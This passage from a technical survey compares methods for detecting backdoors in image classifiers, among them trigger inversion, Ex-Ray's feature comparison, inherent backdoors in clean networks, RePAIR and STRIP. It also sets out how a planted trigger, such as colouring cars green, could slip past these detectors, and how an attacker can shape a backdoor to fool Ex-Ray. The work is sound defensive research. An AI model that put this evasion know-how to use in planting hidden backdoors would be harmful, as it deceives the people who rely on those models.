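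where a = A(x) for each clean image x, and t is the average of m A(F(x)) over the clean images. This is the patch formula again, with activations in place of pixels. A search over activations alone would be too easy, because setting the "frog" activations high enough turns anything into a frog, even in a clean network. FeatureRE therefore also trains F, a small image-to-image network that alters the picture itself, and takes the values t from the altered pictures. The search has three constraints:

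- The altered picture stays close to the original, with a mean squared error of at most 0.15 on normalised pixel values.
- The masked activations are nearly the same for all altered pictures, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
- The mask covers at most 5% of the activations.

FeatureRE flags a model as backdoored if the recovered activation change makes it classify more than 80% of the clean images as the target class. Since the image transformation F can alter each image differently, the trigger no longer has to be small or stay in one place.

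FeatureRE needs ten clean images per class. For each of four attacks on CIFAR-10, Wang, Mei and colleagues mixed 20 backdoored networks with 20 clean ones. FeatureRE correctly classified 98% of the networks as backdoored or clean when the trigger was a patch, 93% when it was the Nashville photo filter, 93% when it was a slight warp, and 95% for an "input-aware" attack that generates a different pattern for each image. In the same test, K-Arm detected none of the 20 networks backdoored with the filter.

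Detection accuracy was lowest, at 85%, for a clean-label attack, in which the attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class. Wang, Mei and colleagues suspect that the trigger's features mix with benign ones in that attack. When they trained networks with an extra penalty to force this mixing, detection accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The mixing also lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 94% to 87%, which they take as evidence that a backdoor cannot work well unless its features are separate from benign ones. That inference depends on the trigger being meant to work on any content.

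### UNICORN: searching for the right representation

*UNICORN* keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but moves the image into another representation before applying them:

x′ = Q((1 − m)P(x) + m t)

P and Q are both neural networks. P moves the image into the new representation and Q moves it back. If P and Q leave the image alone, this is the ordinary patch formula. For a photo filter, the search has to find a representation in which the whole filter amounts to overwriting a few values. The problem to solve is

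minimise over P, Q, m, t and m′: Σ ℓ(f(x′), yₜ)

under four constraints:

1. ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ < 0.01, so moving an image into the new representation and back reproduces it.
2. The mask m covers less than 10% of the new representation.
3. SSIM(x′, x) > 0.85. SSIM is a score of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images.
4. ℓ(B(m′A(x′) + (1 − m′)A(x″)), yₜ) < 0.5, where x″ is a different clean image and m′ is a mask over activations.

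The last constraint requires the network to return the target class even when UNICORN puts a few activations from the triggered image among those of an unrelated clean image. This is the idea behind FeatureRE's hyperplane. Without the constraint, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94% to 65% on one type of network. Adding the constraint to Neural Cleanse raised its detection accuracy on a photo filter only from 52.5% to 55%, so most of the gain on filters depends on the learned representation.

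UNICORN recovered triggers from eight attacks: a yellow patch, a faint blended picture, sinusoidal stripes, three Instagram filters, a warp, and a reduction in the number of colours. It was tested for detection on three of these, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each attack and ten clean images per class. UNICORN correctly classified 95% of networks for the patch, 97.5% for a filter and 92.5% for the warp, compared with 95%, 52.5% and 67.5% for Neural Cleanse.

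### BTI-DBF: finding the benign features first

Both methods have to guess what an unknown trigger does to the network, and they repeat the search for every possible target class. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, reverse the order. A defender knows nothing about the trigger but does have clean images, so their method, BTI-DBF, first finds the activations that ordinary classification needs and treats the others as suspect:

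minimise over m: Σ [ ℓ(B(m A(x)), y) − ℓ(B((1 − m)A(x)), y) ]

Here y is the true label of x. The mask m should select activations that are enough for a correct answer, while the remaining ones, selected by 1 − m, should give a wrong answer. BTI-DBF then trains a generator G that alters images:

minimise over G: Σ [ ‖m(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m)(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ ], with ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ

The generator alters each image to change the non-benign activations as much as possible, while leaving the benign ones as they are and keeping the image within a distance τ of the original. The suspected target class is the label the network most often gives the altered images. The method doesn't search each class separately, so it takes about a minute on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of the time UNICORN needs. However, it requires 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, compared with 100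 for FeatureRE and UNICORN.

Xu, Huang and colleagues tested six attacks: a patch, a blended pattern, a warp, the input-aware attack, a clean-label attack and colour reduction. They trained ten networks per attack and ran every method five times on each. BTI-DBF identified the correct target class in 98 to 100% of runs. FeatureRE did so in only 18% of runs for the warp and 22% for the input-aware attack, far below what its developers' results suggest. These rates cover only backdoored networks, so they don't measure how often each method raises a false alarm on a clean one.

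The generator G also supports two remedies. One retrains the network on images altered by G, with their correct labels. The other trains a second generator to undo the alteration and applies it to every incoming image. Both brought attack success below 10% in all tests, but each is limited by how well G imitates the real trigger.

### BAN: adding noise to the weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, found a flaw in BTI-DBF's first step. Nothing limits the size of the mask, so the search can set m to 1 almost everywhere. B then classifies correctly from all the activations, while 1 − m passes on only zeros. Given only zeros, the network assigns equal probability to the ten classes, which gives a loss of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. Both parts of the objective look satisfied although the mask has separated nothing. In their tests, BTI-DBF flagged only 5 of 20 networks with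 a patch trigger and none of 20 with a blended pattern. Adding a penalty on the size of the mask raised those counts to 18 and 20.

BAN uses the corrected mask and adds a second source of evidence. It disturbs the network's weights w and biases b by small proportions δ and ξ, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images:

maximise over δ and ξ: Σ ℓ(f(x; (1 + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b), y), with δ and ξ at most ε

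For CIFAR-10, ε is 0.3, so a weight can change by up to 30%. In a clean network, the resulting errors spread across many classes. In a backdoored network, the noise tends to activate the shortcut to the target class, so a large share of the errors falls in that class. BAN strengthens this effect by passing only the suspect activations, selected by 1 − m, to the final layer. It reports a backdoor when the predictions concentrate in a single class. The method needs 1% of the training set, or 500 images for CIFAR-10, and does not reconstruct an image of the trigger.

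The table shows how many of 20 CIFAR-10 networks each method flagged in the tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF with penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch | 20 | 14 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| Blended noise | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Hello Kitty overlay | 18 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Warp | 11 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
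| Input-aware pattern | 0 | 15 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| Colour reduction | 0 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Pattern limited to one victim class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The Hello Kitty overlay is the only trigger in this comparison that could be called semantic. Even Neural Cleanse detects most of the networks that have it, as expected for a trigger so similar to a patch.

Neural Cleanse still does better than FeatureRE on patch triggers. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that newer methods search for backdoor features that differ strongly from benign ones, and that patches produce less distinct features than more elaborate attacks do.

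The comparison also shows how much these methods depend on their settings. FeatureRE could not detect even patches with its default thresholds, so Xu, Liu and colleagues loosened them. UNICORN flagged every network with its defaults, including the clean ones, and still flagged 6 of 20 clean networks after adjustment. A defender with one suspect network and no collection of known examples could not tune the thresholds this way. BAN's figures come from its own developers, and the earlier methods all scored lower when others tested them.

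### What filters and warps show

Filters and warps change almost the whole image, and the input-aware attack uses a new pattern for each image. Detecting these triggers is progress because it shows that a search can work without assuming that the trigger is small, stays in one place or consists of replaced pixels, which are three of the four assumptions Neural Cleanse is based on.

These triggers are still much more regular than a semantic trigger such as a green car. The attacker applies the Nashville filter with a single function that works on any picture, so every triggered image has a clean counterpart. The inversion methods search for such a function: F in FeatureRE, the combination of P, Q, m and t in UNICORN, and G in BTI-DBF. Every clean image the defender has, whatever it shows, helps narrow down the function.

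No such function produced the green cars in CIFAR-10. F could in principle learn to paint cars green, but that edit has no meaning for a picture of a cat. The requirement that a triggered image resemble its clean version also makes sense only if the attacker edits images and wants to avoid notice.

### Testing the argument on a green car

In the example network with four activations, let the last one respond to green paint. A red car gives (6, 0, 0, 0). A green car gives (6, 0, 0, 9), which the backdoored network labels "frog". A green truck gives (0, 6, 0, 9), and the network still labels it "truck", because the backdoor works only on cars. Setting the last activation to 9 therefore causes the network to mislabel only cars. A search over all classes at once has the same problem here as in Neural Cleanse. The change works on about 11% of the images, while FeatureRE requires 80% and UNICORN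 90%.

A change that works on every image would have to set both the car and green activations, and probably suppress the truck and fur activations too. This would amount to replacing the picture's content with a green car, which needs a larger mask. F would also have to make the network represent a photograph of a cat as a green car while hardly altering the photograph.

A search restricted to one victim class is more likely to succeed. FeatureRE's published algorithm loops over pairs of source and target classes, and for the pair "car" and "frog" a shift towards green could work on every clean image. The limit on changes to the image may still rule out that shift. Suppose that paint covers a quarter of the image and F turns it from red (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) to green (0.1, 0.5, 0.1), on a scale from 0 to 1 for each colour channel. FeatureRE divides pixel values by their standard deviation, about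 0.2 for CIFAR-10, so the mean squared error is about 1.1, seven times the limit of 0.15. Tinting the paint faintly, by 0.1 in each channel, gives an error of about 0.06, which is within the limit. Whether a faint tint triggers the backdoor depends on the network, and nobody has reported trying it.

The nearest experiment is in the last row of the table. The attack targets only one victim class, in this test making networks classify cars as aeroplanes, and generates a separate pattern for each image. FeatureRE and UNICORN missed all 20 backdoored networks. Xu, Liu and colleagues describe running both methods once per class, which suggests that they did not search pairs of victim and target classes, so the result may be little evidence of how a pairwise version would perform. BAN and BTI-DBF with the penalty each flagged all 20, so limiting a backdoor to one victim class does not hide it from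 every feature-space method. However, the trigger was still an artificial pattern that the attacker added to the images.

BTI-DBF faces another difficulty when the trigger is a natural feature, because its mask counts an activation as benign if ordinary classification needs it. Green probably helps a CIFAR-10 network recognise frogs, and deer standing in grass. If so, the mask assigns green to the benign features and the generator has to leave it unchanged, which excludes the trigger from the search. This problem does not arise with a white square, which carries no information about any ordinary class. BAN uses the same kind of mask, but its noise also acts on the layers before the mask and might still expose the shortcut.

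A rare trigger may also leave weaker traces. Xu, Liu and colleagues poisoned different shares of the training data with a patch and measured how strongly the suspect activations pushed the network towards wrong answers. The loss was 2.06 with 10% of images poisoned but only 0.17 with 1%. The 30 green cars make up 0.05% of CIFAR-10, while the detection tests for patches used a poisoning rate of 5%.

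The defender's clean sample will often contain no green car. Only 30 of the 6,000 cars in CIFAR-10 are green, so a random sample with ten cars, as for FeatureRE or UNICORN, has about a 5% chance of including one. The chance is about 22% for BAN's 500 images and about 71% for BTI-DBF's 2,500. Trigger inversion does not need examples of the trigger, and a clean sample contains no white squares either. But without photographs of green cars, a defender who recovers a greenish change to cars cannot check whether real green cars have the same effect. Even if the sample contains a green car, the network's wrong answer on it is only one error among many. The clean CIFAR-10 network of Sun and colleagues was 88% accurate, which would mean about 30 errors on 250 cars if cars were no harder than other classes.

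Running these methods on the 14 backdoored networks that Sun and colleagues built to test their own detector, SODA, would settle much of this.

### Searching a list of real objects

A defender can also list natural features that might serve as triggers and try each one. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, did this with 50 pictures of accessories from the internet: sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and fake moustaches in various colours. Pasting every object onto faces at many positions and sizes is slow, so they first run a pixel search to find out where to look:

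minimise over v: average of [ ℓ(f(x + v), yₜ) + λ₁ TV(v) + λ₂ ‖v‖₁ ]

The pattern v is added to each clean face x. The total variation, TV(v), measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and keeping it low favours smooth shapes over scattered noise. The last term keeps v small. The resulting pattern need not look like any object. The method then finds the position and size at which each accessory best matches v, pastes the accessory there on test faces, and ranks the accessories by how often the network returns the target class.

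Raj and colleagues trained 50 networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The defender's list contained similar objects but not the attacker's exact ones, such as another model of red sunglasses. The method ranked an object of the right type and colour in its top five for 74% of the networks, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. Adding 101 unrelated objects to the list lowered these rates to 68% and 38%. For 92% of the networks, the method's chosen accessory fooled the network more than 80% of the time, so it often found a working substitute when it missed the original.

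These figures are for a defender who already knows which person is the target. Deciding whether a network has a backdoor at all was harder. In a separate test with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, the method had a true positive rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 50%. This gives a Youden's J of 0.44 (the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raj and colleagues suggest that the false alarms reveal accidental backdoors. Even if so, a defender would still reject half of clean networks.

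All the triggers in this study are objects that the experimenters pasted onto faces, so each triggered image has a clean counterpart and the pixel search has an object to find. Neither is true when the trigger is the colour of a car, which nobody can paste on. A defender who suspects that colour matters can still test a list of candidates, by collecting photographs of cars in ten colours and checking whether the network mislabels one group. The difficulty is the number of attributes to consider, since lighting or a background can also serve as a trigger, and the defender needs real photographs for each.

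### Reversing the effect without finding the trigger

Brosch and Maag (2026), in *RePAIR*, drop the search for a trigger and try to undo what it does. Their method is for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture, for example as car, road or person. A backdoor in such a network might make it label all car pixels as road whenever a certain object is in view. Brosch and Maag describe the effect on one pixel as a transfer of probability:

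q = p + ξ(eₜ − eᵥ)

Here p is the list of class probabilities without the trigger and q is the list with it. The trigger moves probability ξ from the victim class v to the target class t, and eᵥ and eₜ mark the positions of those classes in the list. Moving ξ back would restore the original answer. The defender knows neither ξ nor the two classes, so RePAIR estimates the correction from the network's activations. It relies on the observation that the final layer of a backdoored network may output "road" while earlier layers still represent a car.

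RePAIR works in four steps:

1. It goes through a pool of unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger, and looks for a pair of classes where the internal activations match one class but the output names the other.
2. It selects images in which the activations for the victim class appear intact and uses them as a reference. If there are too few, it does nothing.
3. In a new picture, it marks the pixels where the activations and the output disagree in the same way.
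4. It moves the activations of those pixels towards the reference, runs the rest of the network again and, if necessary, adjusts the scores of the two classes.

ConSeg, one of the attacks tested, uses a natural object such as a motorcycle as its trigger. On street scenes from the Cityscapes data set, RePAIR reduced ConSeg's success rate from 86% to 1.5% on one type of network and from 89% to 0.5% on another. Segment Cleanse, a version of Neural Cleanse for segmentation, left the rate at 86% on the first network and lowered it only to 75% on the second. Averaged over eight attacks, accuracy on clean images with RePAIR was about one percentage point higher than without a defense on the first network and 3.5 points lower on the second.

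The motorcycle trigger is a separate object from the cars whose labels it changes, and Brosch and Maag did not test a trigger that is an attribute of the victim itself. Their approach still suits a green-car trigger better than a search for a universal change does. A network that classifies green cars as frogs but green trucks correctly must still represent the difference between a car and a truck at some point, and RePAIR uses that kind of evidence. Finding the pair of classes would be harder. RePAIR needs triggered images in its pool to detect a systematic disagreement, and an image classifier gives only one label for each green car, whereas a segmentation network supplies thousands of affected pixels per image.

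## Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary class feature

Trigger inversion can also fail in the opposite way, by finding a small, effective trigger in a network that nobody has attacked. Ordinary class features can act as such triggers, even when they cover little of the picture. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran a trigger search on clean CIFAR-10 networks, and a pattern it produced for the class "deer" resembled antlers. In another of their examples, a 25 × 25 pixel patch showing the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made a clean network trained on ImageNet classify 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos.

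Such patterns limit how large a trigger a defender can search for. In the second round of the TrojAI competition, the planted polygon triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. Liu and colleagues scanned the round's 552 clean networks with Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), which uses the behaviour of individual neurons to narrow down the possible target classes before it searches for a patch. When they allowed patches of up to 3,200 pixels, ABS raised false alarms on more than 400 of the networks. A search that allows patterns as large as a car will find an apparent trigger in most clean networks, so the defender needs a criterion other than size.

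### 315 backdoors in ordinary networks

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how common these patterns are in 54 normally trained models from public sources, including the official PyTorch website. Forty were image classifiers for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and 14 were language models. They found 315 inherent backdoors, their term for backdoors that exist without any tampering, with at least one in every model.

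Their definition has four conditions. The model is accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger makes it return a chosen class, the same trigger operation works on most images, and a person would still recognise the original content. A computer search cannot check the last condition directly, so Tao and colleagues replace it with a limit on how far the trigger may move the image. They set the limit at the size of a planted trigger of the same kind. The search then solves

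minimise over φ: Σ ℓ(f(g(x; φ)), yₜ) + λ · penalty(distance between g(x; φ) and x)

where g is a trigger function with adjustable parameters φ, and the penalty rises steeply as the distance approaches the limit. For changes to pixels, g is the patch formula with a mask and pattern that may differ from image to image. For filters and other changes of style, g converts the image into features, alters them with a small network layer and converts the result back into an image. Most searches used 300 images for ImageNet networks and 100 for CIFAR-10.

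To decide what to look for, Tao and colleagues sorted known attacks by the quantity each one keeps small. The table lists their four categories for images, with the average success rate of the best triggers they found in 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks.

| What stays small | Type of trigger and average success rate |
|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | Fixed patch 88%; patch that moves from image to image 84%; input-aware pattern 58%; composite (half of the image comes from another class) 100% |
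| Overall size of the pixel changes | Faint pattern 96%; slight warp 32% |
| Largest change to any one pixel | Blended picture 86%; reflection 80%; stripes 69% |
| Change in features | Photo filter 68%; change of style 90% |

The composite figure provides little evidence of hidden weaknesses, because so large a change would probably affect any classifier. The small patches are more surprising. In a clean ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 94% of the 50,000 validation images to one class, while the planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Warps were the exception, and Tao and colleagues conclude that clean networks have no inherent warp backdoor. A warp bends lines in a specific way that does not occur in ordinary photographs.

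### Where they come from

Tao and colleagues attribute inherent backdoors mainly to the training data. They computed triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures, and most of these triggers worked more than 70% of the time on five other networks. They also trained three networks, each on a different random 80% of the data. A patch computed for one network worked on the other two 81% to 96% of the time, and all three patches were mostly blue. Any two of these samples share at least 60% of the full data set, so some transfer was to be expected.

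Architecture and training settings mattered less. Triggers generally worked better on networks of the same family, and training with fewer images per step lowered their success rate by about 20%, though it stayed near or above 50%. Inherent triggers also do not all look like class features. In one comparison, a trigger computed on a vision transformer showed features of the target class and succeeded 80% of the time on the transformer and 72% on a ResNet-50. The triggers computed on the ResNet-50 looked like random pixels and rarely worked on the transformer.

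All of these triggers came from optimising against a trained network, so they could still reflect quirks the networks share. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, removed that step. They searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, used statistical controls to discard chance correlations, and then tested the patterns on networks. The patterns shifted the networks' outputs in predictable ways, were more targeted than generic image corruptions, and transferred across architectures. This is more direct evidence that the data set is a cause, because the search did not use the attacked networks.

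A semantic trigger can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary regularity in the data. If most green things in a data set are frogs, a clean network may already be more likely to predict "frog" for green objects. An attacker who relabels 30 green cars as frogs strengthens a link that the data already contain. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature.

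### False alarm or real weakness

Researchers disagree about whether an alarm on a clean network is a mistake. Liu and colleagues call it a false warning. They argue that natural triggers inevitably exist between similar classes and that the model's creators aren't to blame for them. Tao and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, treat inherent backdoors as vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit as effectively as planted ones. An attacker with a working patch has no reason to care how the weakness arose, but a customer deciding whether to trust a supplier needs to know whether somebody tampered with the model.

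Natural triggers are also harder to remove than planted ones. Liu and colleagues applied the unlearning step from Neural Cleanse to five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, and measured success by the size of the smallest working trigger. In the backdoored networks, the average size rose from 19 to 97 and accuracy fell by one percentage point. In the clean networks, the average size rose only from 26 to 60, and accuracy fell by nearly three points. Accuracy fell more in the clean networks because natural triggers rely on features that the network needs for its ordinary task.

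### How Ex-Ray compares features

Liu, Shen and colleagues designed Ex-Ray to sort triggers that another method has already found. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (2022), the published version of the work, starts from the premise that a backdoor changes the model's answer through features the target class does not have, while a natural trigger consists of the features that ordinarily distinguish the two classes. Ex-Ray compares these features in a late layer of the network.

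As before, A turns an image into activations and B turns activations into a label. For an image xᵥ from the victim class V and an image xₜ from the target class T, Ex-Ray looks for the smallest mask M that satisfies both

B(M A(xₜ) + (1 − M)A(xᵥ)) = T

B(M A(xᵥ) + (1 − M)A(xₜ)) = V

Swapping the masked activations between the two images must also swap their labels. Liu and colleagues give the example of a face recognition network. If exchanging two people's noses is enough to exchange their identities, the mask should include the nose but not the mouth, even though exchanging both would also work.

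The full procedure has five steps:

1. An existing method such as ABS finds a trigger that moves images of V into T.
2. Ex-Ray computes a mask M₁ for the difference between clean images of V and clean images of T.
3. It computes a second mask M₂ for the difference between clean images of V and the same images with the trigger.
4. It discards the trigger as natural if Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂), where β is 0.8 by default. The left side measures the overlap between the masks, and the right side is a fraction of the smaller mask.
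5. If the overlap is too small, Ex-Ray checks whether each mask can do the other's job. It still discards the trigger if exchanging the masks produces the intended labels more than 80% of the time.

If no trigger survives, the network passes as clean.

Suppose a network has four activations, which respond to wheels, frog legs, the color green, and white squares, and only the first two separate cars from frogs. Then M₁ is (1, 1, 0, 0). A patch that looks like frog legs has the mask (0, 1, 0, 0), which lies within M₁, so Ex-Ray discards it. A white square has the mask (0, 0, 0, 1), which does not overlap with M₁, so Ex-Ray reports a backdoor.

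The exchange has to work in both directions because some natural triggers hide features of the victim class instead of adding features of the target class. Covering a car's wheels, for example, could make a network less likely to classify the image as a car. A mask that only selects features to copy from frogs to cars would miss this. In the second TrojAI round, a one-way version of Ex-Ray caught 157 of the 276 networks backdoored with polygon triggers, while the symmetric version caught 198. Each raised 19 false alarms on the 552 clean networks. ABS alone, with patches of up to 900 pixels, caught 254 but raised 218 false alarms.

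### Results on composite and reflection triggers

Because Ex-Ray classifies a trigger by its features, the search before it can allow much larger patterns. Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two attacks. In a composite attack, the trigger is a combination of features from ordinary classes, such as a car and an aeroplane together, which the network labels "bird". In a reflection attack, the trigger is a whole picture that appears as a faint reflection, like one in a photograph taken through a window. They allowed ABS patches of up to 600 of the 1,024 pixels for the composite attack and 256 for the reflection attack.

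| Trigger | Method | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | ABS | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Composite | ABS with Ex-Ray | 5 of 5 | 4 of 20 |
| Reflection | ABS | 5 of 5 | 17 of 20 |
| Reflection | ABS with Ex-Ray | 5 of 5 | 3 of 20 |

ABS alone was useless at these sizes because it flagged nearly every network. Adding Ex-Ray raised Youden's J from 0 to 0.80 for composite triggers and from 0.15 to 0.85 for reflections. These figures come from only five backdoored networks per attack, but a later test with 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks per attack gave 85% accuracy for both. Liu and colleagues report 80 to 88% accuracy for Ex-Ray across these and two other kinds of complex trigger, compared with 50 to 70% for Neural Cleanse, ABS and K-Arm.

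The recovered patterns fit the explanation. For the composite attack, the pattern had wheels, which the target class, birds, does not have. For a reflected triangular sign with the target "aeroplane", the pattern showed parts of a triangle. In both examples the trigger was foreign to the target class, as Ex-Ray's premise requires. Unlike a green car, both kinds of triggered image also had clean counterparts.

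### Results on attributes

Sun and colleagues also ran Ex-Ray on their 21 networks. It gave each network a probability of being under attack.

| Image collection | Backdoored networks | Clean networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 0.98, 0.91 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.94, 0.82 | 0.22 |
| GTSRB | 0.98, 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.89, 0.68 | 0.29 |
| MNIST-M | 0.64, 0.45 | 0.46 |
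| ASL Alphabet | 0.11, 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.05 |

Ex-Ray scored nine of the 14 backdoored networks above 0.6, including both green car networks, and scored every clean network below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 gives a Youden's J of 0.64, far better than Neural Cleanse or K-Arm achieved on the same networks. However, the scores do not identify a victim or target class, so a high score does not prove that Ex-Ray found the planted trigger.

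Sun and colleagues conclude that Ex-Ray fails to separate clean from backdoored networks on the last three collections. On MNIST-M, one backdoored network scored slightly below the clean one. On ASL Alphabet and Caltech-101, the backdoored networks scored higher than the clean ones, but all four scores were 0.23 or lower, about the same as for clean CIFAR-10 networks. A defender testing any one of these networks alone would have judged it clean.

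The initial search may explain part of this failure, since Ex-Ray cannot recover a trigger that the search missed. On the backdoored Caltech-101 and hand sign networks, K-Arm had found only triggers between look-alike classes. If the search before Ex-Ray found only the same pairs, Ex-Ray correctly discarded them as natural and had no other candidates that could reveal the backdoor.

### When the comparison must fail

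Ex-Ray would discard some planted triggers even if the search were perfect. If every activation in the trigger's mask M₂ also belongs to the class mask M₁, with at least the same value, then the overlap Σ min(M₁, M₂) equals Σ M₂, which is also the size of the smaller mask. The condition in step 4 becomes Σ M₂ > β Σ M₂, which is true for every β below 1, so Ex-Ray discards the trigger.

This happens when the planted feature resembles the target class. Suppose the network in the four-activation example also uses green to tell frogs from cars, so M₁ is (1, 1, 1, 0). The green car trigger has the mask (0, 0, 1, 0), and Ex-Ray classifies it as an ordinary frog feature. Liu and colleagues found a real case among the TrojAI networks. The planted trigger was a red polygon, but the victim and target signs differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white, and Ex-Ray classified the network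 as clean.

Ex-Ray can also mistake a planted trigger for a natural feature when the trigger works through features of the victim class. Because the comparison is symmetric, M₁ contains the features that identify a car as well as those that identify a frog. A trigger that acts on the wheels has the mask (1, 0, 0, 0), so Ex-Ray dismisses it too. Attribute triggers are prone to this because they are properties of the victim. Sun and colleagues note that in their MNIST-M network, which has a blue background trigger, the shape of the digit 8 contributes to the answer "3" along with the background. If the recovered trigger consists mostly of strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3, Ex-Ray will treat it as natural.

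The measured scores only loosely fit this argument. Green is a plausible frog feature, yet the two green car networks scored 0.98 and 0.94. Either these networks did not rely on green to separate cars from frogs, or the search found a trigger that also included other features. The network that labels a kangaroo on grass as a face scored only 0.23, although grass is not a feature of faces. The search can therefore fail even when the trigger does not overlap with the class difference.

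An attacker can also create the overlap on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with an 8 × 8 patch as the trigger and an extra penalty that pushed the activations of triggered images towards those of the target class. They increased the weight of the penalty in steps and compared the network with 20 clean ones. Ex-Ray flagged the backdoored network at every strength where the attack still worked, but its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 20% and then to 65%. By then, the penalty had also reduced the network's accuracy from 89% to 82%. An attacker who relabels natural images could try for the same overlap with less loss of accuracy by choosing a target class that already shares the feature.

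## Detecting triggered inputs by disturbing them

A defender can also test each picture as it arrives while the model is in use. This avoids one difficulty of trigger inversion, guessing what the trigger looks like, because any picture used in an attack already contains the trigger. A run-time test makes altered copies of the incoming picture, has the network classify them, and compares the results. If a white square makes a network classify a picture as "frog", the rest of the picture hardly matters, so the classification should stay the same under changes that would alter an ordinary prediction.

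This reasoning applies less well to a green car. The trigger is a property of the car, so a disturbance tends either to hide both or to leave both recognisable.

### STRIP: blending the input with other pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed a test that researchers have since tried on several kinds of natural trigger. It has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the incoming picture x and blend each with a different, randomly chosen clean picture. In most of their experiments N is 100.
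2. Run the network on every blend, which gives a list of class probabilities for each.
3. Compute the entropy of each list and take the average.
4. Flag x if the average is at or below a threshold.

The average entropy is

H(x) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

where pₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i for the nth blend. The entropy is 0 when the network is certain of one class. It reaches about 3.3 bits when the network considers ten classes equally likely.

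The defender has no triggered pictures, so STRIP sets the threshold using clean ones. The defender computes the entropy H for a set of clean pictures, fits a normal distribution to the results, and picks the threshold that would flag a chosen share of clean pictures by mistake. For one CIFAR-10 network, clean pictures had a mean entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so allowing 1% false positives put the threshold at 0.28.

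H measures how unsure the network is about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the predicted classes vary from blend to blend. If the network confidently gave every blend of a picture a different label, H would be near 0 and STRIP would flag the picture. The two descriptions agree only if blending makes the network uncertain about ordinary pictures, as it did in these experiments.

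STRIP detects nearly all inputs with patch triggers. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it missed none of the triggered images in the main tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Its worst result was for a small square on handwritten digits, where it missed 1.85% at a false positive rate of 1%. Ten blends were enough for traffic signs, and they added about 6 milliseconds to the usual classification time of 4.6 milliseconds.

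Unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP does not need the trigger to be small. It caught every picture with a Hello Kitty overlay that covered the whole image at 30% opacity. The trigger also does not have to be easy to see. STRIP missed only 0.1% of pictures with an almost invisible patch at 10% opacity.

### A patch and a pair of sunglasses

Suppose the network recognises faces and STRIP blends two pictures in equal parts. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

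A patch of black and white squares has a contrast of 1. Blending it with an evenly lit area of another face reduces the contrast to 0.5, but the result is still a checkerboard, which no ordinary face contains. Dark lenses with a brightness of 0.05 on skin with a brightness of 0.6 have a contrast of 0.55. Blending them with another face whose brightness is also 0.6 raises the brightness of the lenses to about 0.33 and reduces the contrast to below 0.28. The lenses then resemble the shadow under a brow, and the other person's eyes show through them.

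The network might then respond as follows (the probabilities are invented):

| Incoming picture | Typical probabilities for a blend | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean face | 0.5 for each of the two people | 1.0 |
| Face with the patch | 0.99 for the target, 0.01 for someone else | 0.08 |
| Face with sunglasses | 0.5 for the target, 0.25 for each of the two people | 1.5 |

With a threshold of 0.28, STRIP flags the input with the patch and passes the one with the sunglasses. The backdoor still affects the third picture, since the target is the most likely answer. But the sunglasses no longer override everything else, and the network splits its probability among three people, which makes its prediction less certain than it is for a clean face.

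### Results on faces and rotated objects

Gao and colleagues give black-rimmed glasses as an example of the attacks that STRIP is meant to stop, but did not test them. Wenger and colleagues tested STRIP on worn objects, using the original code and a threshold that allowed 5% false positives. Sarkar and colleagues ran it on their face filters and facial expressions with 1% false positives.

In a third study, *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used rotation as the trigger, training networks to give a chosen label to traffic signs or faces turned by a certain angle. Like an attribute trigger, rotation adds nothing to the scene, and an attacker can physically tilt a stop sign. But each digitally rotated picture has a clean counterpart, the upright original. The researchers set STRIP to wrongly reject 10% of clean pictures.

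| Study | Trigger | False positives allowed | Triggered pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | Sunglasses | 5% | 41% |
| | White tape | 5% | 39% |
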